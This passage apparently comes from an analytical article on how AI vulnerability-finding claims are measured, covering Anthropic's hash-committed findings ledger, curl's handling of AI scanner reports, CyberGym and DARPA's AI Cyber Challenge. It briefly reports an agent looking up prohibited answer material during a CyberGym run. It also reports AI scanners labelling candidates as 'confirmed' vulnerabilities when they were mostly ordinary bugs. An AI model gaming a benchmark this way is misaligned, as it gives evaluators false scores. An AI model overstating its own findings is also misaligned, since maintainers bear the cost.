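Anthropic can't publish a report about an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. But if it keeps the report secret, outsiders can't check that the report exists. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking readers to trust it, and that something about its figures seemed "fishy".

The ledger deals with part of this problem through hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard function whose output is 512 bits long. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its string, or to write a second document with the same string.

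According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company prepares a file for each finding in a fixed format, with the name of the project, the location and description of the bug, the steps to reproduce it, the time of discovery, and the severity ratings from Claude and the firm. The file also contains a hash of the program or input that demonstrates the bug. Anthropic publishes a hash of the whole file in the ledger and keeps the file secret until the disclosure window closes. It then publishes the file, so anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

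If the two match, the report existed by the time the hash became public, and nobody has altered it since. Anthropic could not, for example, quietly lower Claude's severity rating after a maintainer disagreed with it. When a firm revises its own rating, the revised rating appears next to the one in the original file. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash from the ledger, so it can't commit to a thousand reports and later hide the failures without breaking that promise.

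A matching hash doesn't show that a report is correct, because a false report can be hashed just as a true one can. It also doesn't show that the bug was new, since someone else may have found it earlier. Until Anthropic publishes the file, outsiders can't tell whether the hash came from a real report or an empty document. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps only the hash and the date, so outsiders never learn what the report claimed. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, which leaves more than 30,000 candidates without any public commitment.

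The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can rely only on the date the hash appeared in public, for instance in a saved copy of the page. Garrity pointed out in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, and that the listed release date for a finding's details did not match the day they appeared.

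### VulnCheck's reviews and Anthropic's explanations

In June, Garrity found that the ledger listed only 27 findings as fixed, although Anthropic counted 88 published advisories. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used in April to showcase Mythos Preview. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline for publication, and the ledger had not changed since its launch. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw.

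By September the ledger listed 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn ones and two duplicates. Garrity argued that a ledger with more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixes casts doubt on the true-positive rate, which was then 91.4%. The numbers are correct, but the counts of fixes and withdrawals don't measure how many findings were true. A true bug can stay unfixed for months, depending on how quickly its maintainer works. A withdrawal doesn't always mean that the finding was false. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if it learns that the bug was already known, or if someone edits the report, because the edited file has a new hash and needs a new entry. Anthropic could show how many withdrawn findings were false by publishing the reason for each withdrawal, including those made before the findings' details became public.

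VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on November 9, repeated the comparison with larger numbers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger:

| Status in the ledger, November 2 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
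| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Poireault describes the 5,276 entries that are neither withdrawn nor duplicates as validated, but most had not been reviewed by any outside firm.

**Duplicates.** In the ledger, a duplicate is an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, while a bug that others already knew about counts as withdrawn. Anthropic says it found many duplicates among the findings it had reported, marked them in the November update and stopped counting them, which made the total number of reports to maintainers lower than in October. VulnCheck took the sudden appearance of more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's definitions do not support this reading.

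This explanation answers VulnCheck's point about other discoverers, but it suggests that Anthropic sent maintainers many duplicate reports. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. A month later the dashboard counted 3,225. The removal of 1,654 duplicates would account for nearly all of the difference if most of them were unverified reports. In that case, about a third of the unverified reports repeated another one, and maintainers had to find that out themselves or wait for Anthropic to do so. The 37,966 candidates may also include duplicates. Anthropic defines a candidate as a distinct crash or hypothesis, yet more than a fifth of the entries in the ledger turned out not to be distinct bugs.

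In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and 462 advisories, but the ledger had 202 fixed findings, and separate lists of advisories gave other totals. Some of these differences are harmless. Anthropic counts both CVE records and the advisories that maintainers publish on GitHub, and one finding can have both. It counts an advisory as soon as someone assigns it a number, even if the flaw has no patch, but lists it only after publication. The advisory count can therefore be higher than both the number of patches and the number of advisories on the public list.

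The largest mismatch in November was between the 217 findings marked fixed in the ledger and the 629 marked patched on the dashboard. Cornelißen checked both and concluded that the 217 are those of the 629 with the ledger status "fixed". Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but its disclosure rules suggest a reason for the gap. The company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details, so that users have time to install the fix. In September, Garrity could match all 202 fixed entries to named projects, and Anthropic names a project in the ledger only after the disclosure window has closed. Anthropic therefore seems to mark a finding as fixed only when it reveals the finding, and to leave patched but still hidden findings listed as reported.

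The 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap, however. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by September 8 at the latest, so the wait for all of them had ended by October 23. If Anthropic had published them on time, the November 2 ledger would have shown about 421 fixed findings, minus any it had since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. It showed 217, so Anthropic is probably also behind on publication. On November 16, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

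VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September is therefore accurate for the ledger but misleading about repairs, because the dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208 over the same period. Even 208 is few compared with the thousands of reports maintainers had received.

**Flaws patched before Anthropic reported them.** In September, Garrity counted 18 revealed findings whose patches came out before Anthropic's report. His June review mentions a similar case in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic says it looks for existing fixes before writing a report, but this check evidently misses some.

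A flaw that was patched before it was reported may still be the model's own discovery, because the model may have found it months before the report, when no patch existed. If Anthropic had published the hash before the patch came out, the file would prove that the company already had the report. If the hash appeared only afterwards, outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic's own record of the discovery date and couldn't rule out that the model had seen the fix.

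Anthropic now expects such overlaps to become more common. On November 16, it wrote that different people were finding the same bug more often, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be one that another can find too. From January 2027, it will allow 30 days before publication for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. It will also publish technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Shorter deadlines leave less time for somebody else to find the flaw first, but they do not apply to candidates still waiting for review. In November, there were more than 31,000 candidates that no outside firm had examined.

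## Repeated AI scans of curl

Anthropic's ledger includes few of the maintainers' reasons for their verdicts, but the curl project publishes its reasons. curl is a command-line tool for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, lets other programs do the same. It has about 176,000 lines of C and an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Since 2025, several AI systems have scanned this code one after another, and the same small team has judged the results. In November 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's systems sent 45 reports in a single email, and Stenberg gave the team's verdicts on them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

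### How the team judges a report

curl's security team has seven members. One of them, Daniel Stenberg, founded the project and works on it full time. The team rates each vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, and has the authority to issue CVE entries for curl itself. It also aims to make every report public once it has dealt with it, including the wrong ones, a rule that Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls important.

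The team usually rejects a report if curl's documentation already describes the behaviour. It also rejects flaws it considers "lower than LOW", which are real mistakes that almost no user could run into. One of these concerned certificate checks for web addresses that begin with a dot. An attacker would already have needed privileged local access to exploit it, so the team fixed the bug in December 2025 without issuing a CVE entry. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, and MITRE sided with the team in June 2026. Stenberg defends this strictness by pointing out that security teams worldwide have to install updates after each new entry, which is wasted work if the flaw never harms anyone.

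Stenberg observes in *ignore the slop* that AI systems are still bad at telling whether a bug is a vulnerability, and so are human reporters.

### From ZeroPath to Mythos

In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported what seems to be the first real curl vulnerability found with AI. A month later, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team more than 200 potential problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The team merged about 50 fixes. The rest were false positives, minor issues not worth changing, or points on which the team disagreed. Rogers later sent lists of 47 and 158 more, and Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE sent about 20.

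This surprised Stenberg, because curl's developers already ran several conventional analysers and dealt with every warning. He thinks one main reason is that ZeroPath reads the source code without building it, so it examined parts that hardly any other tool had looked at. Conventional analysers need a working build, and developers can build curl in countless combinations for different systems. By May 2026, scans with ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities.

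The next scan used Mythos Preview. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan for him, and he received the report on May 6. It listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to a note in the report, which Stenberg quotes on daniel.haxx.se, the model had confirmed each finding by inspecting the source code a second time. Nobody else had checked the findings, so they were still candidates.

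The team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them.

### One batch with two true-positive rates

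Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches open-source projects that have enrolled in it. curl joined in late October 2026, and on November 5 it received an automated email that announced 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low. The team's initial verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict of curl's team | Reports | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
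| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the situation backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The true-positive rate is 91% (41 of 45) if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The same people judged the same reports, so the difference comes entirely from the definition of a true positive. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, where outside firms also count every real bug.

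The 11% is a fair test of the model's judgement, unlike the share of vulnerabilities among the Firefox reports, because the email presented all 45 findings as vulnerabilities and the scanner had put another 23 in a separate group of ordinary bugs. Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

The 11% is hard to compare with curl's earlier rates because by November the team had deliberately raised its threshold and was classing more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. If the team had accepted two more of the 45, the rate would have been 16%, so a couple of borderline verdicts could account for the whole gap.

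The threshold rose partly because of the team's workload. In October, when the team was struggling to keep up, Stenberg announced that he would decline more reports of flaws that do not hurt any user. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many candidates arrive. But the team can't raise it at will, because reporters can appeal for a CVE entry and anyone can now publicly contest the team's verdicts on minor flaws.

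The two definitions also give very different rates for a batch of 29 reports that AISLE sent in August. AISLE, which sells its scanner and features curl in a customer story, writes that the curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities, rejected one and judged the other 22 to be minor bugs.

| Batch (2026) | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Rejected | Rate for any defect | Rate for vulnerabilities |
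|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 20% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 97% | 21% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 91% | 11% |

These rates can't be used to rank the tools. The Mythos batch had only five reports, so one verdict changes its rate by 20 percentage points, and it excludes about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities. A review in June had an even lower rate of confirmed vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. The curl team confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

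### Why a later scan finds less

Each scan makes the next one harder, because the team fixes the bugs the tool found, and those tend to be the easier ones. Suppose a program contains 60 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, and a tool finds 80% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones. It finds 52 bugs, which the developers fix. A second tool with the same success rates then finds only about 13 of the remaining 48. A better tool, which finds 90% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones, would find 66 bugs if it went first but only about 22 if it went second.

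This calculation assumes that the two tools find bugs independently. If they tend to find the same ones, the second tool finds even fewer.

The order of the scans also affects the true-positive rate. If two equally capable tools each also raise ten false alarms, the first has a rate of 84% (52 of 62) and the second has a rate of 57% (13 of 23).

The earlier tools had all led to more fixes in curl than Mythos did, but when Stenberg compared them, he noted on daniel.haxx.se that the first ones "had many more and easier bugs to find".

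Even so, people kept finding vulnerabilities in curl. The project published 18 CVE entries with its June release and ten with the next one in September, and Stenberg announced 24 fixed vulnerabilities in October. More people were searching, with better tools, and every release brings new code that may contain new flaws. AISLE (2026) credits Stenberg's post about Mythos with prompting a wave of research on curl. The order effect is a reason to expect fewer findings from the same search on the same code, but it doesn't predict how many vulnerabilities a project will confirm in a year.

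### Was Mythos an advance?

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. He acknowledged that it might be a little better, and that curl was only one program.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported mixed reactions. Some people in the industry argued that the result reflected the quality of curl's code, which many people and tools had already examined, and pointed to Mozilla's success with Mythos. Others thought the model should have found more if Anthropic's claims were true. One commenter considered it "highly improbable" that Mythos had found the only vulnerability left in curl. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organisations with access to the model had told him of similar results.

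The commenter was right. The June release fixed a vulnerability, found by AISLE, that had been in curl since March 2001, so Mythos must have missed it in May. Several of the other flaws fixed in June were probably also in the code Mythos scanned. The quality of curl's code may explain why Mythos found no easy bugs, but it can't fully explain why Mythos found only one vulnerability.

But one scan is weak evidence of what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues needed about a thousand runs to find several dozen bugs in OpenBSD, and the curl scan may have been a much smaller search. The results also depend on who uses the tool. Rogers, who had sent the long ZeroPath lists in 2025, was working for AISLE by June and reported all six vulnerabilities the company found for that release, so some of the credit given to the two tools may belong to him.

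On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system on the code, and the next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, takes the six vulnerabilities among the 29 reports as evidence that a specialised system can outperform those of the leading AI companies.

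AISLE went last and still found more, so the order effect can't explain this result. Its system evidently finds some flaws that the other two miss. However, the team had already fixed the flaws that Mythos and Codex Security found in earlier scans, and nobody knows how many of those AISLE would have caught. Companies that sell scanners also have little reason to publicise scans that find nothing.

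All six vulnerabilities were low severity. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a far more serious one, which she had found with OSS Scanner. It let a malicious server make curl use memory that curl had already released, and in rare conditions could have let the server run its own code on the user's machine. The team rated it high severity, the first such rating since October 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the flaw was already in the code in August, AISLE missed it. Stenberg does not know which model the scanner uses, so the discovery can't be credited to Mythos. It probably mattered more to curl's users than AISLE's six combined.

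Stenberg's narrower claim is supported, because nothing in the May report pointed to a marked advance. The broader claim, that the excitement was mostly marketing, needs more evidence than a single late scan of one unusually well-tested program. The Firefox results are better evidence. Mythos followed an earlier model there too and still found far more bugs, although this was partly due to Mozilla's improved search system.

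### The end of the bug bounty

From April 2019, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments over the life of this bug bounty.

The quality of the reports fell in 2025. By July, about 20% of the year's submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* reported that in one week that December, the team received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none. Meanwhile, skilled people using AI tools were producing good reports, including those for all three vulnerabilities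 that were awaiting publication a week earlier.

Stenberg first tried other remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them publicly, which worked to some degree. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the temptation to send careless reports for money. Stenberg had acknowledged beforehand that this might also deter some highly skilled researchers.

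The number of reports dropped at first, though curl's simultaneous switch from HackerOne to GitHub may have contributed. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. But the slop had almost disappeared, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at its 2024 level or slightly above. The end of the rewards may have helped, but better models were probably the main cause. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than two dozen projects told him they had seen the same change.

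Better reports made more work for the team. It can close a false report once someone has refuted it, but for a real vulnerability it also has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Automatic checkers are of limited use here. By Stenberg's count, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and he thinks a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them. Most of the others are not errors that a crash detector would catch.

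By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could recover. It feared a flood of reports when it reopened, but it received only seven in the first week and had confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

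Since October 26, the project has asked reporters to post suspected flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because he sees no other way for the team to cope.

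## Tests that mix known errors with new ones

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in curl, so the recall of these scans is unknown. Evaluators can include known errors in a test, either documented past errors or ones they plant themselves, and calculate recall for those. Anything else a tool finds is a discovered item.

### CyberGym's documented flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 documented flaws in 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. In the main task, Level 1, an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act over many steps) receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix. It has to reproduce the flaw by producing an input that crashes the old version of the software but not the fixed one. A crash detector is run on both versions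 to check this.

Level 0 comes closer than Level 1 to measuring the recall that matters for discovery, because the agent gets only the code. At Level 1 it also gets a description that tells it what to look for. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at Level 1 but only 3.5% at Level 0. Its Level 0 rate was also 3.5% (five of 142) on flaws that became public after its training data ended, so there is no sign that having seen flaws in training helped it. The Level 0 figure may still understate what the model found, because an agent gets no credit for triggering a different flaw.

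The first scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 led with 17.9%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description, in late 2025, of the weaker Opus 4.5 as close to solving every task, unless Anthropic counted attempts differently. On August 26, TrendAI (2026) announced that its own system had scored 97%, up from the previous leader's 93.2%.

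The 97% score is for a whole system, which includes the model and the software around it. TrendAI credits that software, and about 30% of the system's successful inputs involved no call to a language model. In the company's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

depthfirst considers Level 1 saturated. Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself, for instance when the description of a flaw does not match the fix. The company therefore warns that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills.

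The answers to these tasks are also public. Tencent's (2026) system reproduced 1,265 of 1,506 flaws (84.0%) with the model GLM-5.1, but Tencent did not block internet access. It discarded and repeated the runs in which it caught the agent looking up prohibited material, so the score depends on whether it caught every such lookup.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing four models' scores on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference, but GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% on the older flaws to 5.6% on the newer ones. With only eight successes on the newer flaws, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers can't repeat the comparison for models trained on later data, because every flaw in the benchmark was public by April 2025.

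The successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, prove it with an input and write a patch.

### From 831 crashes to 34 flaws

While trying to reproduce a known flaw, agents sometimes produced an input that also crashed the fixed version. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but such a crash means that either the fix was incomplete or the agent had found another flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore collected all 759 of these crashes, from 60 projects.

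They ran the 759 inputs on the latest version of each program, and only 35 still caused a crash. Maintainers had presumably fixed the flaws behind most of the others. The team then traced the 35 crashes to their causes by hand and merged those with the same cause, which left nine previously unknown flaws. These had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

To find incomplete fixes, the team used a program to compare crash reports from the agents' unexpected findings with those from the original flaws, then examined the closest matches by hand. In 18 cases, the fix was incomplete. The team corrected the benchmark by replacing the supposedly fixed versions with ones in which the flaw was gone.

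The researchers also ran a deliberate search for unknown flaws, giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects without any descriptions.

| Search | Crashes | Crashes on latest version | Distinct unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reproduce known flaws | 759 | 35 | 9 |
| Open search, GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Open search, GPT-5 | 56 | 56 | 22 |

Four flaws appeared in both open searches, so these searches found 25 distinct flaws, bringing the overall total to 34. Such overlaps can also help estimate how many flaws remain. The first row had 84 crashes for every new flaw, while the others had only two or three. The first row includes old versions of the software, and many agents had attempted the same tasks, so most of the drop from crashes to new flaws probably came from removing repeats and flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The difference between the rows is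 therefore weak evidence about accuracy.

The paper's abstract reports 34 unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes, while its introduction gives numbers that add up to 35 and 17. Both total 52, so the team may have reclassified one unknown flaw as an incomplete fix. Even with a crash detector, a person has to decide what kind of finding each crash is.

GPT-5 found three times as many unknown flaws as GPT-4.1 and also scored higher on the known ones. The team concludes that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are weak evidence for that, since any two models have an even chance of ranking in the same order on two unrelated tests.

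### The AI Cyber Challenge

Evaluators can plant new errors so that the answers aren't already published. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from real open-source software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

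The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand. They based them on past vulnerabilities but did not copy any, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. A few of the flaws counted as planted were natural ones that the organisers had found and kept back.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems, so it overstates what any one of them would be expected to achieve. Recall also depends on the organisers' records of how many flaws they planted. DARPA originally announced 70, which put recall at 77%, and the correction to 63 raised it by nine percentage points even though the teams had found no more flaws.

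The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, including one that a project's maintainers had independently found and fixed. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. The competition paid teams to keep looking, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning, or a report that correctly linked these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each, so the average must include many successes per flaw. Dividing the total by the 79 distinct flaws found (54 planted and 25 real) gives about $4,500 per flaw. This is a better guide to the cost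 of a discovery, although it also covers the patches.

Counting distinct flaws was difficult here too. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources. Other systems counted too few flaws. The organisers had planted five in one large function of the program shadowsocks-libev, differing only in their line numbers. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one flaw and so missed most of them. However, all five were instances of the same mistake, and some systems repaired them with a single patch, so a maintainer might reasonably have called them one bug.

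A system's own checks could also reject true findings. One planted flaw in systemd crashed the program only the second time an input ran. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded a correct answer.

### The price of a wrong submission

A team could have tried to raise its recall by submitting everything, so the organisers penalised inaccuracy. They multiplied a team's points on each task by

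1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. The formula is lenient at first and then becomes severe. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one at 50% lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. At 5%, roughly the share of genuine vulnerabilities among curl's submissions in 2025, a team would have lost 81%.

An input that did not reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate. A correct but repeated input counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate, because extra inputs help to test patches. Zhang and colleagues note that all seven teams therefore submitted crashing inputs as soon as they had them. Redundant patches did count as inaccurate.

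The penalty for inaccuracy changed the ranking. Before deductions, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished third instead of second and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. A milder formula would have reversed the two places. Anyone who combines recall and accuracy in one score has to decide how many false positives a true finding is worth, and that choice can change the ranking.

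The organisers also sent the teams 13 warnings about possible flaws, five of which were false. This tests triage directly, because the organisers know how many warnings are false. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, accepted two of the five false warnings. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, judged ten of the 13 correctly. Thirteen warnings are too few to give a dependable error rate, but the design would work equally well with several hundred.

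### Errors in published AI papers

The same method works outside security. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. One pass lists possible mistakes and a second removes those it classifies as false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two conferences and a journal, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

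These were only candidates, so the team estimated the true-positive rate and recall separately:

| Measure | What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers | 263 confirmed (83.2%) |
| Recall | 90 inserted mistakes in 15 altered copies of five papers | 60.0% found |

The researchers judged the 316 candidates themselves, each checking the papers assigned to them. They drew the 60 papers at random, but only from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a reader. Fewer than a third of all the papers qualified, so the 83.2% may not hold for the rest.

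To measure recall, the researchers chose five papers that members of the team had co-written. They made three copies of each paper, inserted six mistakes into every copy and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 66.7% of the inserted mistakes in mathematics but only 53.8% of those in cross-references. If the 90 mistakes were independent, the margin of error on overall recall would be about ten percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because the mistakes came from only five papers.

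Together, the two measures give an estimate that neither could give alone. If the checker flags *F* mistakes per paper, a share *p* of them is real, and it finds a share *r* of all real mistakes, then the average paper contains

*F* × *p* / *r* = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

mistakes. The result is very sensitive to *r*. If the checker finds only 30% of natural mistakes, the estimate doubles to about 13.

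Bianchi and colleagues also report that the average number of mistakes flagged in papers from the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages and found that longer appendices did not explain the whole increase. But the checker's accuracy may differ between older and newer papers, and the tests of its accuracy, one on 60 papers and one on five, are too small to show whether it does.

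### Are planted errors like natural ones?

All recall estimates from planted errors assume that a tool finds natural errors as often as planted ones. The AI Cyber Challenge provides good evidence that this assumption fails. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the competition's software for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had made some of the flaws easy in order to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

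If DARPA's total of 54 is right, the competing systems found 32 of the 34 flaws that the fuzzer could find (94%) and 22 of the other 29 (76%). For 15 of those 22, the task pointed the system to a recent code change, which left much less to search. A few planted flaws were marked with a string containing the word "flag", as in hacking contests.

The final's tasks all used the OSS-Fuzz tools, and Google's service continuously fuzzes many projects that use them, so the natural flaws that remain tend to be ones a fuzzer can't easily reach. Nobody had tested for the planted flaws before the competition, which would make them easier to find on average. But two of the planted flaws in curl involved cryptographic calculations that no team could handle.

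Recall on planted flaws would be a misleading estimate of recall on natural ones. If the teams had also found 86% of the natural flaws, the 25 they found would imply a total of 29, and it isn't credible that they missed only four in 54 million lines of code. The maintainers of curl, one of the projects, confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and November 2026, although some of those may be in newer code and most are not the kind of error that a crash detector catches. Organisers also tend to plant errors that a program can check, so the recall they measure applies to those types of error. It may be far lower for others.

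The mistakes inserted into AI papers have a similar problem. Unlike inserted mistakes, natural mistakes in a published paper have got past its authors and usually several reviewers. If the mistakes that survive review are harder to spot, the checker's recall on them is below 60% and the average paper has more than 6.5 mistakes. But reviewers may also ignore trivial slips in notation that a model easily notices, which would raise recall. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the checker's recall on inserted mistakes.

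CyberGym does not have this difficulty, because its flaws arose naturally. But fuzzers found all of them, so they are a poor sample of the flaws that fuzzers miss. Their fixes are also public. Tests that plant no flaws, such as FrontierCyber from Irregular, give a realistic success rate per objective but do not measure recall for flaws.

A compromise is to transplant a real flaw from one program into another. The flaw is realistic, but no published report describes it in its new place. *ZeroDayBench* reportedly takes this approach. It tests whether agents can find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source software. In its first results, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks autonomously, but developers have since released much stronger models. Each flaw counts for 4.5 percentage points, so the test can distinguish only models that differ widely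 in ability. Transplanting also solves only part of the original problem, because a model may recognise the pattern from the first program, and the flaw has not survived years of testing in the new one.

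## The Erdős problems and the check for novelty

Many evaluators in mathematics use a public list of questions that nobody is thought to have answered, instead of planting errors and so knowing the answers in advance. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers and constantly posed problems, sometimes offering a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these problems on a website. By September 2026 it listed 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They range from passing remarks that hardly anyone pursued to the unit distance conjecture of 1946, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

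A model's solution to an "open" problem from this list may not be a discovered item, because "open" on the website only means that Bloom does not know of a solution. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", and mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

### The October 2025 claim

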